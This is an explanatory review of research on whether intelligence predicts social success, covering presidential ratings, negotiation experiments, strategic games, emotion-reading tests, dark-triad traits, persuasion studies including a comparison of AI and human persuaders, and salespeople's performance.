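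Researchers have had to estimate the presidents' IQs from biographical records, because none of them took a test for the purpose. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) reports that the best predictor of rated performance is Intellectual Brilliance, a trait broader than IQ that combines intelligence with qualities such as curiosity, inventiveness and wide interests. Once Simonton accounts for this trait, IQ adds nothing to the prediction. Biographers who admire a president may also describe him as more brilliant, and historians' ratings would then agree with the estimates even if intelligence had made no difference. Election margins are less affected by that bias, but they depend on the opponent and the economy, and there have been too few presidents to separate those causes from the effect of intelligence.

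## Intelligence and negotiation

Researchers can study negotiation by giving many pairs of people the same problem, letting them bargain and adding up what each person gets. In the few studies that also measured intelligence, more intelligent pairs tended to reach deals with a larger total gain, but more intelligent individuals rarely took a larger share of it.

### Creating value and claiming it

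Suppose an employer and a job applicant have agreed on everything except salary and working from home. The employer earns 80 points for getting its way on salary and 40 on working from home, while the applicant earns 40 on salary and 80 on working from home. If they compromise on an issue, each side earns a proportional share of its points.

| Deal | Employer | Applicant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
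| They meet halfway on both issues | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| The employer gets its way on salary and the applicant on home working | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| The same trade, but the employer gives up a quarter of its salary points | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| The applicant gets her way on both | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Both sides do 20 points better by trading one issue for the other than by meeting halfway. These 40 extra points come from value creating. In the third deal, the applicant also does some value claiming by keeping her side of the trade and pushing for a bit more salary. She gains 10 points and the employer loses 20. The employer still does as well as it would by meeting halfway, so it might agree.

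The two sides are unlikely to find the trade unless each learns what the other wants. Many negotiators never look for it because they assume that anything good for the other side must be bad for them, a mistake known as the fixed-pie bias. Being open is also risky, because an employer who finds out how badly the applicant wants to work from home can demand a large pay cut in return.

### Why intelligence might help

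Smithey Fulmer and Barry (2004), in *The Smart Negotiator*, found it puzzling that so few researchers had studied intelligence in negotiation, since intelligence predicts performance in many similar tasks. They argued that it should affect how people gather information, make decisions and choose tactics.

Intelligent negotiators learn faster, so they should work out sooner what the other side wants. In the job example, the applicant might notice that the employer keeps returning to salary and hardly mentions home working. Intelligent negotiators should also judge offers more accurately and be less prone to biases, including the fixed-pie bias, which should raise the total gain. Smithey Fulmer and Barry expected the benefit to be greatest in complex negotiations, where people have to adapt quickly.

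By this reasoning, intelligence should help more in negotiating the contract for a shopping mall than the price of a used car. Barry and Friedman had tested a similar prediction six years earlier on two groups of business students, in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*.

### Haggling over a price

In the first experiment, 184 pairs of students bargained over the price per unit of an industrial product. The seller could not go below $10 and the buyer could not go above $35, so each pair had $25 to divide. A small part of each student's course grade depended on the result. Barry and Friedman measured general cognitive ability by scores on the GMAT, the admission test for business schools.

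Cognitive ability had almost no correlation with a student's own gain (0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers). An extreme first offer tends to pull the reply towards it, and students with higher ability were no better at resisting this.

Range restriction cannot explain much of the weakness of these correlations. The students averaged about 600 on a test with an overall average of about 500, and their scores varied less than those of test-takers in general. But if the standard deviation among all test-takers was 100, the usual correction raises the correlations only to 0.16 for buyers and 0.03 for sellers. Sampling error could matter more, because results from samples of this size are compatible with true correlations, before correction, of up to about 0.24 for buyers and 0.17 for sellers.

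Social traits mattered more than intelligence. Extraversion is one of the best predictors of who leads a group, but extraverted buyers got worse deals (r = -0.26), apparently because they let the seller's first offer influence them too much. When a clearly extraverted student bargained with a clearly introverted one, the average price was about $18 if the extravert was selling and $23 if the extravert was buying.

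Students who aimed for a better price tended to get one, with a correlation between target and gain of close to 0.6 for both buyers and sellers. Barry and Friedman asked about targets only after the negotiation, so some students may have adjusted their memory to fit the result. Even so, students' targets seem to have mattered far more than their cognitive ability.

Barry and Friedman suggest that haggling over one price depends mostly on nerve and tactics. Their instructions also gave each student the company's goal and limit, so a clever student had little left to work out.

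### Finding a better deal for both sides

The second experiment gave clever students more opportunity to use their intelligence. In each pair, one student represented the developer of a new shopping mall, and the other represented a large store that planned to rent space there. They had to write a contract clause on how freely the store could change the use of its space or sublet it. They had no list of options or table of points, so they had to invent solutions and judge what each was worth.

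Forty-three of 49 pairs of students reached an agreement in a negotiation between a developer and a store. Two doctoral students who did not know the purpose of the research rated each contract for its value to each side and for how well it served both. A pair's combined GMAT score correlated at 0.40 with the contract's total value and at 0.50 with how well it served both sides.

Pairs with more high-ability negotiators reached deals with more total value. Barry and Friedman split the students into higher-ability and lower-ability halves. Total value, which could range from 2 to 14, averaged 8.9 when both members of a pair came from the higher-ability half, 8.0 when one did and 7.5 when neither did.

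Negotiators with higher cognitive ability did not keep the extra value for themselves. When the student representing the developer had higher ability, the contract tended to be better for the store (a correlation of 0.50) and possibly worse for the developer (-0.26, which could be chance). Students with higher ability who represented the store did not get measurably better contracts for it. Barry and Friedman think that negotiators with higher ability understood what the other side needed and could provide it without giving up much, but did not get more for themselves in return.

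These results come from only 38 pairs with complete data, and with so few pairs, a correlation of 0.40 could reflect a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6. The raters also judged only the written contracts, and abler students may have written clearer ones. The general pattern fits the theory, because the advantage appeared in the task that required invention but not in the one that required nerve.

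### A negotiation with pay at stake

*Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test in Switzerland with money at stake. The 130 participants, mostly students, were paired with someone of the same sex and similar age. In each pair, one person played a recruiter and the other a new employee, and they had up to 30 minutes to agree on eight terms of employment, such as salary, vacation days and moving expenses.

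Each issue had five possible settlements, and each player had a private table showing how many points every settlement would earn. The players had directly opposed interests on two issues. They wanted the same settlement on two others, though neither knew this at the start. Each of the remaining four issues was worth more to one player than to the other, as in the job example above, so the players could trade. Everyone received 60 Swiss francs for taking part and between 9 and 32 more depending on their points. One pair failed to agree, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

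Participants took a 20-minute reasoning test with numbers, shapes and words. They also took two tests of emotional skill. In the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, they watched 83 short video clips of actors and chose which of 14 emotions each actor was expressing. The other test covered emotional intelligence more broadly and included questions on how emotions arise and change.

Reasoning scores were unrelated to the results. Across all participants, they had a correlation of -0.01 with the pair's total points and 0.02 with the person's own points. The researchers acknowledge that they had a limited chance of detecting small effects. They calculated that detecting effects of 0.2 to 0.3 would require 90 to 199 observations, but they had only 64 for total points, one for each pair.

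Schlegel and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each role. A recruiter's reasoning score had an estimated effect of 0.21 standard deviations on the pair's total, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to about 0.5. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the correlation in the mall experiment, so the study neither refutes the earlier finding nor clearly supports it.

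They offer other reasons for the difference. The mall negotiation was open-ended, which gave clever people more room to invent solutions, while this one had fixed issues and options. The GMAT also tests a wider set of skills than their reasoning test. They reject range restriction as an explanation because reasoning scores varied more than scores on the emotional tests. That argument is weak because comparing the spread of raw scores on two different tests does not show whether the participants' reasoning ability varied as much as the general population's.

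Emotional skill had clearer effects. Recruiters who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with higher total points (an effect of 0.31), as did those who scored higher on understanding emotions (0.42). When the researchers analysed both skills and reasoning together, only understanding emotions still predicted total points. The employee's skills made no clear difference to the total, perhaps because recruiters usually lead the conversation.

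The extra points again went to the other party, as employees earned more when the recruiter was good at recognising emotions, while the recruiters earned neither more nor less. Counterparts also found people with this skill more cooperative and likeable. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that such people do not use what they notice only for their own benefit. By contrast, an earlier study of business students found weak evidence that better readers of emotion earned slightly more for themselves, possibly because those students were bargaining in front of classmates and cared about their reputations.

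The researchers tested several skills, two roles and four outcomes, so a few of the positive results may be due to chance. Emotion recognition correlated moderately with reasoning (0.36), but reasoning had no clear effect on the points, so it could not explain the effect of emotion recognition.

### The wider record

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, found in a meta-analysis that general cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted negotiation results, including each side's own gain, the joint gain and the negotiators' satisfaction. They concluded that most negotiation researchers had been wrong for decades to think that differences between people hardly mattered, a view they traced to an early review of limited data.

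Schlegel and colleagues found four earlier studies that measured general cognitive ability, including the one by Barry and Friedman. All four reported a small positive relation between ability and the pair's total gain. Only two had measured satisfaction or the relationship between the negotiators. One found no link with ability, and the other found that the counterparts of higher-ability negotiators were slightly more satisfied, though that result was borderline statistically significant.

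Sharma and colleagues also found stronger effects in field data than in laboratory studies. Students in a half-hour exercise may have little opportunity to use their abilities, so laboratory studies could underestimate the effects. But field researchers have trouble measuring success. In his dissertation, *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation* (2015), Sharma noted that there was still no valid and reliable scale for rating how well someone negotiates, and he set out to develop one.

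Hillary Elfenbein, who worked on the meta-analysis, also reviewed the field in *Individual Differences in Negotiation*. She reports that intelligence and creativity consistently help negotiators reach agreements that benefit both sides, but that the strongest predictors of success are expecting to do well and feeling comfortable with negotiating.

### Good negotiators whom intelligence tests miss

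In 2008 Elfenbein and four colleagues asked whether some people are better negotiators than others, whatever the reason. They divided nearly 150 business students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with everyone else in the group, using a different scenario each time, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. The researchers could then see whether someone who did well against one person also did well against others.

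According to *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, a summary from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, consistent differences between people accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in negotiation scores. A test that measured those differences perfectly could correlate with the score in a single negotiation at up to 0.68, the square root of 0.46. A trait with a correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4 of the 46 percentage points.

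The researchers had given the students many tests and questionnaires, covering intelligence, creativity, personality, attitudes, age and looks, and hardly any of these predicted which students were consistently good negotiators. The same centre's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that a positive attitude and high expectations went with doing well. This fits the earlier finding that students who aimed higher got better prices.

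One explanation is that consistency comes from habits that IQ tests do not measure, such as always asking for more or giving way at the first sign of annoyance. Sharma found that assertiveness and compassion predicted results even after he accounted for intelligence. In a separate meta-analysis in the same dissertation, he found that showing anger tends to win concessions but makes the other side less trusting and less willing to work with the angry negotiator again.

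Some of the consistency in negotiators' results may not come from skill. In a later article with the same title as her review, *Individual differences in negotiation*, Elfenbein argues that people behave differently depending on whom they face. She cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned negotiators reputations for toughness, and those reputations affected how others bargained with them. Someone who looks formidable could therefore do well against everyone without bargaining any better than their opponents.

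The 46 per cent may also be too high for other settings. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (2018), tried to separate a person's general ability from how well that person suits a particular opponent. If the same two people negotiated twice, the first negotiation would affect the second, so the researchers recruited twins. While one twin bargained with a counterpart, the other bargained elsewhere with that counterpart's twin, which stood in for a second negotiation between the first pair. In these negotiations over a fixed amount, the particular pairing explained more of the economic results than stable differences between individuals did.

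Intelligence tests mostly do not measure what makes some negotiators consistently better than others, so a negotiator who improves at abstract reasoning will not necessarily get better at winning a larger share.

### Strategic games

Economists have found clearer advantages for intelligent people in games with simple written rules. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), David Gill and Victoria Prowse had groups of three play a guessing game ten times. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won a prize. A player who expects the average to be 50 should choose about 35. A player who expects the others to choose 35 should choose about 25, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all choose zero.

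In a guessing game, players who scored higher on Raven's matrices chose numbers closer to zero, learned faster and earned more. They also reasoned further ahead when their opponents were high scorers too, while lower scorers did not adjust to their opponents. The high scorers' greater earnings are a form of value claiming, since only the closest guess wins.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied cooperation in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), mainly using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more in any single round by cheating, but both earn more over time if they cooperate. After each round there was a three-in-four chance of another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. The researchers put people with higher and lower Raven's scores into separate groups without telling them why. Over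 many matches, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more, and so earned more. The difference was large mainly in games where players had to give up a quick gain to avoid a later loss.

Cooperation in these games resembles the mall negotiation, where pairs of able students also created more value together. Abler players earned more for themselves in the guessing game, but not when they haggled over a price. In the guessing game, everyone knows the rules and the prize, and a player wins by predicting how far the others will reason. When two people haggle, neither knows the other's limit, and a stubborn opponent can refuse a reasonable offer. This difference fits Patel's complaint that games leave out almost everything except strategic reasoning.

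## Intelligence and skill at reading people

Players in the guessing game could predict their opponents from a few written rules. In ordinary life, people have to work out what others feel and want from a tone of voice, a glance or an indirect remark. Psychologists disagree about whether this skill is part of general cognitive ability. If it is, as Yudkowsky's remark about charisma and the brain implies, more intelligent people should be better at reading others. Otherwise, someone could be brilliant at abstract problems and no better than average at reading people.

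### How psychologists test the skill

In the most direct tests, such as the Geneva test used in the Swiss negotiation study, people name the emotions that actors portray. Scoring is easy because the researchers know which emotion each actor meant to show. But emotions are easier to see in actors than in people trying to hide them, and many tests use only still photographs.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or eyes test, is meant to measure a subtler skill. Participants see photographs cropped to show only a person's eyes and choose which of four words, such as "upset", best describes the person's state of mind. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues introduced it in 1997 because existing tests were too easy for adults. Those tests mostly checked whether a child understood that someone else could hold a false belief, and many autistic adults pass them despite finding social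 life very difficult.

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, the correct word for each photograph is the one judges agreed on, because nobody asked the people photographed what they were thinking. Someone who read a face more accurately than the judges and chose a different word would lose marks. Test-takers also need to know what the words mean. According to *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies with 8,611 people, scores correlate at 0.33 with tests of emotion perception, 0.29 with other tests of inferring what people think, and 0.25 with vocabulary.

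Some of those other tests use short stories. In one, a character says "I want to wear that blue shirt but it's very creased", and the participant has to explain what the speaker is hinting at. Stories are closer to real conversation than photographs, but understanding them also requires the verbal reasoning that IQ tests measure.

Emotional intelligence tests are broader. The best known, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, includes questions about how emotions arise and how to manage them. Few such questions have a provably right answer, so they are scored against the answers of experts or of most other people. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* lists studies that found faults in the test or the theory behind it.

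Self-reports are the weakest method. They ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", which are easy to agree with, and people who misread others may not know that they do. People's ratings of their own skill at perceiving emotions are largely unrelated to their test scores. According to Emotion Researcher, self-ratings also overlap with personality and intelligence, and do not predict performance once researchers account for those.

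### How closely the scores follow intelligence

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020), the largest review of the subject, combined 471 correlations from 133 samples and found an average of 0.19. The average was similar whether studies measured knowledge, abstract reasoning, spatial ability, memory or mental speed, as one would expect if the link comes from the general factor that all of these share.

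School achievement, including scores on the SAT, an American university admission test, was unrelated to emotion recognition. This is surprising because admission tests correlate at about 0.82 with intelligence tests, so one would expect them to correlate at roughly 0.16 with emotion recognition. Range restriction may explain the discrepancy, since researchers often recruit students from a single university.

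Baron-Cohen's team found a correlation of only 0.09 between IQ and the eyes test in 254 people and concluded that the test was independent of general intelligence. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) pooled 77 correlations covering 3,583 people and found an average of 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 0.29. Baker's team requested data from the many researchers who had measured IQ for other reasons and never published its correlation with the eyes test, so the average is unlikely to have been inflated by researchers publishing only the clearest results.

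The link does not seem to come only from vocabulary. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, found a correlation of 0.49 with verbal ability and a much weaker one with nonverbal ability, but across all the studies that Baker and colleagues collected, the correlations for verbal and nonverbal tests were almost the same. The correlation did vary with the IQ test used, averaging 0.15 in studies that used the Wechsler tests and 0.32 in those that used others. The Wechsler studies included more people with psychiatric or developmental conditions, but Baker's team could not establish that this caused the gap.

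The next table compares these results with two others, again converted into percentages with Dunlap's formula. The figure for emotional intelligence comes from a 2004 meta-analysis by David Van Rooy and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, as cited by Baker's team. The last row comes from a conference abstract, *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability*.

| Measure of reading people | Evidence | r with intelligence | Chance that the higher on one is also higher on the other |
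|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition tests | 133 samples | 0.19 | 56% |
| Emotional intelligence | 2004 meta-analysis | 0.22 | 57% |
| Eyes test | 3,583 people | 0.24 | 58% |
| Common factor behind recognising emotions and faces | 218 people | 0.40 | 63% |

If IQ and emotion recognition correlate at 0.19, the average person with an IQ of 130 would recognise emotions better than about 65 per cent of people. About 35 per cent of people with that IQ would still be below average, so intelligent people who read others poorly, like Yudkowsky's chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, would be easy to find. If the correlation is 0.40, the average person with an IQ of 130 would do better than 79 per cent of people, and only about 19 per cent of people with that IQ would be below average.

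### How poor tests shrink the link

Schlegel's team found higher correlations in studies whose tests were more reliable, covered more emotions, or showed the face, voice and body together. Weaker tests therefore probably make the link look smaller than it is. The eyes test has a reliability of about 0.73, and correcting for this raises its correlation from 0.24 to 0.28 (0.24 divided by the square root of 0.73).

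But a test can be reliable and still measure only a narrow part of a skill, as a spelling test does for writing. The eyes test correlates at only 0.29 with other tests of inferring thoughts, which suggests that each captures a fairly small part of what they have in common. If all the tests reflect one underlying skill equally well, each correlates with that skill at the square root of 0.29, or 0.54. If intelligence is related to the tests only through that skill, its 0.24 correlation with the eyes test implies a correlation of about 0.45 with the skill (0.24 divided by 0.54).

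Both assumptions are generous, but a study that tried to measure a shared factor directly found a similar figure. *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability* reports that people who are good at reading faces tend to be good at reading bodies and voices as well. In a second group, of 218 people, a broader factor covering both emotion recognition and face recognition correlated at 0.40 with a brief verbal intelligence test.

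Most of the overlap between the eyes test and other tests of inferring thoughts seems to come from something other than general cognitive ability, even with some allowance for measurement error. Baker's team raise the possibility that tests of social skill correlate with one another largely because intelligence affects them all. Among healthy adults in the studies they cite, the other tests correlate with intelligence at between 0.18 and 0.40, and the eyes test correlates with it at 0.24. But intelligence alone would then produce a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.10 between the eyes test and the others, well below the actual 0.29. The rest of the overlap could come from a social skill or just a shared test format.

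### Emotional intelligence among the mental abilities

Many psychologists arrange mental abilities in three layers, a scheme called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. General cognitive ability is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid intelligence and visual processing are in the middle, and narrow skills such as solving a particular kind of puzzle are at the bottom.

MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, asked where emotional intelligence belongs in this scheme. They compared statistical models of how people's scores on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test and on ordinary mental tests cluster. One model had a single ability behind all the scores, another had separate but correlated abilities, and others combined a general factor with narrower ones. They concluded that emotional intelligence could be a broad ability in the middle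 layer, alongside fluid intelligence and visual processing.

That result came from one much-criticised test, so in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019) repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people. Their results also supported placing emotional intelligence among the broad mental abilities.

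In this scheme, social skill depends partly on general cognitive ability but is distinct from it. Someone who is good at abstract reasoning will tend to be somewhat better than average at understanding emotions and at rotating shapes in their head, but may still be poor at either. The way researchers score the tests weakens this conclusion, because a test scored by the most common answer may partly measure knowledge of what people conventionally say about emotions. Intelligent people could learn this more easily without being any better at reading the person in front of them.

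### People who make their teams better

Scores on such tests matter more if high scorers also do better with others. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) looked for people who improve a team more than their own skill at its task would predict. They used the same approach as in the later experiments on managers, but with teams that had no one in charge.

Participants first worked alone online, memorising words, pictures and stories, searching for the highest value of a hidden mathematical function, and completing abstract patterns. They also took a 26-question version of the eyes test. They then came to a laboratory at Harvard and did similar tasks in randomly formed groups of three, joining up to four different groups over two visits. The final sample was 255 people in 343 groups.

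Weidmann and Deming called people team players if their groups consistently scored higher than predicted. Having a member one standard deviation better on this measure raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of the same increase in a member's skill at the task.

Being a team player correlated at 0.16 with scores on the eyes test and at 0.05 with IQ. The researchers measured IQ with pattern puzzles based on Raven's matrices. Being a team player had no clear relation to extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, education or gender. Weidmann and Deming conclude that team players have more social intelligence but not a higher IQ.

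The researchers adjusted for each person's skill at the tasks, one of which was the same kind of pattern puzzle as the IQ test. This removed most of the effect of IQ before they looked for it, so the result does not show that IQ fails to help a team. Without that adjustment, people's total contribution to their groups correlated at 0.37 with IQ and 0.30 with the eyes test. The difference between 0.16 and 0.05 is also small for a sample of 255. If the two tests correlate at about 0.24, as in Baker's meta-analysis, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

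As a check, the researchers also had 85 of the groups try to break a code, a task they had not used to identify team players. Groups whose members were better team players on average did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. A group's average score on the eyes test and its average IQ predicted success about equally well, at 0.19 and 0.22. Weidmann and Deming also combined the eyes test and the team-player measure into one estimate of social skill, which predicted team performance about as well as IQ did.

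The researchers suspect that team players get others to try harder. Groups with good team players were more likely to keep working for the full time allowed, and they also did better when members worked on separate parts of a task with little contact. Everyone received the same pay however well the group did, so one person could have had a large effect on how hard the others tried. If the researchers are right, this is a modest form of influence over people, and a higher IQ adds little to it, though it does help with solving the problems.

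Reading emotions has also helped people in other tasks, including leading teams that had to share information. It may help in bargaining too. In *Reading your Counterpart* (Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues, 2007), sellers from Singapore who were better at recognising facial expressions got better deals.

### The manipulative genius

In films and novels, brilliant people are often cold manipulators. The stereotype is that clever people are both more inclined to use others and better at it. Psychologists have mostly studied the inclination, through three traits they call the dark triad. Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating willingness to use people, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness.

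*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposing hypotheses about how intelligence relates to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to have these traits, perhaps because they can escape the usual consequences of treating others badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they have trouble succeeding in more accepted ways. Across 48 samples and 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were between -0.05 and 0.03, which supported neither hypothesis.

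Both could still be true of different people and cancel out. The results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. Machiavellianism correlated slightly positively with intelligence among students (0.08) and slightly negatively among other adults (-0.04), but even these correlations are close to zero.

Later studies have found similar results. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies and found correlations from -0.06 to 0.08, according to Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes online psychological tests. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, another meta-analysis, reports only a small association between intelligence and psychopathy. In its own sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking found that higher IQ correlated with lower narcissism (-0.20) and sadism (-0.24) but was unrelated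 to Machiavellianism (-0.02).

Most of these studies rely on self-reports, which are a particular problem here because skilled manipulators have good reason to deny being manipulative, and intelligent ones may see more easily what a question is meant to detect. O'Boyle's team suggest asking people who know the participants instead. If clever manipulators hide their traits more successfully, the true correlation is higher than the measured one, though nobody knows by how much.

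If intelligence and Machiavellianism are unrelated, highly intelligent manipulators are no more common than expected by chance. About 2.3 per cent of people have an IQ above 130, and about the same share are equally far above average in Machiavellianism, so about 1 person in 1,900 would be in both groups.

The studies provide much less evidence on whether intelligent manipulators are more successful. Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus concluded in a 2011 review, which O'Boyle and colleagues cite, that Machiavellianism is unrelated to emotional intelligence or to skill at working out what others think. People who admit to manipulating others do not seem unusually good at reading them. Michels notes that almost no research has yet examined how the dark traits relate to social intelligence.

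## Intelligence and persuading or selling

Hardly any studies have directly tested whether intelligent people are more persuasive, although such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give a few hundred people an intelligence test, have each of them argue the same case to many randomly assigned listeners, and measure how far the listeners changed their minds. Most persuasion researchers instead vary the message or the speaker's apparent expertise, and those who compare persuaders seldom test their intelligence. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who enjoy thinking, people who think quickly, and salespeople.

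### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thought. It is a self-reported preference rather than an ability, but it correlates modestly with intelligence test scores. People with more education and higher-status jobs tend to have more of it, according to Purdue News' *Thinkers enjoy added influence* (1998).

In *Need for Cognition and Interpersonal Influence* (1998), Donna Shestowsky, Duane Wegener and Leandre Fabrigar tested whether people high in need for cognition get their way in two-person decisions. They recruited 74 students at two universities and paired those high in need for cognition with those lower in it. Both partners read a summary of a civil case about an air accident and a legal analysis of it. They didn't know that one partner's analysis supported the defence and the other's supported the opposing side.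 They then discussed the case and had to agree on a verdict.

The students lower in need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) were twice as likely to accept their partner's view as their partner was to accept theirs. Partners also rated the students higher in need for cognition as more persuasive, with more arguments and more valid ones.

Someone can win a discussion like this by persuading the other person or by refusing to give way. Briñol, Becerra and colleagues (2005), in *El efecto de la necesidad de cognición sobre la influencia interpersonal*, note that people who enjoy thinking think a lot before forming opinions, which makes their opinions hard to change. The students who enjoyed thinking more may therefore have won partly because they were harder to persuade. Their partners' praise is also weak evidence, since students who have just given in have a reason to say that the arguments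 were good.

Any estimate of the effect of intelligence is a guess. Suppose each pair had one partner from the upper half of the need-for-cognition scale and one from the lower half, and one partner always gave way. A two-to-one ratio of wins for the keener thinker would then imply a correlation of about 0.36 between need for cognition and getting one's way. If need for cognition correlates with IQ at 0.3, and IQ helps only through it, IQ would correlate with getting one's way at about 0.1. Even that is uncertain, because 74 students make only 37 pairs, so the keener thinker's true share of wins could be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

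### Quick thinking and charisma

In 2016 William von Hippel and colleagues published two studies of charisma, with 417 participants according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic*. The participants took an intelligence test, and they answered general knowledge questions and did visual tasks as fast as they could. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were. International Business Times' *Quick thinking makes people charismatic* reports that faster participants were rated more charismatic, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence and personality.

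Mental speed is one of the abilities that contribute to general cognitive ability, so these results suggest that one narrow part of it may matter more for charisma than the whole does. Von Hippel expected mental speed to be linked to charisma, but he did not expect that it would seem unrelated to social skills overall. He described this result in an interview that the American Association for Physician Leadership published as *fast thinkers are more charismatic*.

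A quick answer is useful in conversation, but speed should matter less in a letter or a prepared speech, where there is time to think of a better argument. The studies also measured only what friends thought of the participants, and people may find a friend charming without being persuaded by them.

### How much persuaders differ

Even a trait that perfectly predicted persuasive skill would matter little if all persuaders had about the same effect. The best figures on how much persuaders differ come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic instead.

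| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned | 43 | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |

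Most of these estimates have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They are probably much more intelligent than average, though nobody tested them. They beat random members of the public by 3.6 points, but they also had years of practice, had time to prepare and could earn large bonuses, so intelligence can account for only part of that gap.

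Persuaders within the same group differed even less. After correcting for chance, the researchers found a standard deviation between persuaders of about 0.7 points, and they detected no differences among the debaters before coaching. If IQ correlated with persuasive skill at 0.3, a persuader with 15 more IQ points would move listeners by about 0.2 points more on the 100-point scale, and even a perfect correlation would raise that to only 0.7.

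The true spread may be larger, because each random member of the public had only about eight conversations. The tournament results can be used to check this. The 1,154 entrants held 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment. If persuasive skill had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the true top tenth would beat the average by 1.2 points. The people selected beat random members of the public by 2.5 points. Practice and better pay could explain the rest, but if selection alone explained the full 2.5 points, the standard deviation would have to be at least 1.4. Even then, differences between persuaders would be small compared with the 4.7 points that an unprepared member of the public achieved.

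Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed minds more, and that the number of claims mattered more than the number of words. Intelligence could plausibly help here, since knowing a lot and recalling it quickly both raise scores on intelligence tests. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, so a persuader who makes up facts fluently might do as well as one who knows them. Coaching led the debaters to make 54 per cent more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

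When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the average effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Selling as a field test

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that listeners in persuasion experiments have little at stake. Studies of selling partly address this problem, because a customer who is persuaded has to pay instead of just moving a slider in a survey. Companies also record sales results.

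Richardson and Norgate cite *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues, 1998), which found that intelligence correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople but 0.04 with their actual sales. At those correlations, the more intelligent of two salespeople would have the better ratings 63 per cent of the time and the higher sales 51 per cent of the time.

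The contrast between ratings and sales could be smaller than it looks. Both correlations are averages over many studies, and the studies that recorded ratings didn't necessarily record sales, so the two may come from different salespeople selling different things. The correlation with ratings is also unusually high. Sackett and colleagues (2023) estimate the correlation between cognitive ability and performance in jobs of all kinds at 0.22 in data from this century, and cite an estimate of 0.31 from older studies.

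Intelligence correlated with sales at only 0.04, and noise from luck, the product and the territory cannot be the main reason. Such noise would hide the effect of any trait, but Vinchur and colleagues found that other traits predicted sales well. Achievement, the ambitious and hard-working part of conscientiousness, correlated at 0.41 with sales and only 0.25 with ratings. Potency, the forceful part of extraversion, correlated at 0.26 with sales and 0.28 with ratings.

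Intelligent salespeople sell no more than others, yet supervisors think highly of them. Business Psychology's *Latest Findings* offers a guess based on a similar pattern for age, which correlated at 0.26 with supervisors' ratings and -0.06 with sales. Intelligent and older salespeople may spend time helping younger colleagues, which would raise their colleagues' sales and lower their own. Supervisors may also value things that intelligence helps with, such as knowing the products and writing clear reports. Or intelligent salespeople may be better at impressing their boss than at persuading customers, which would still be a kind of influence.

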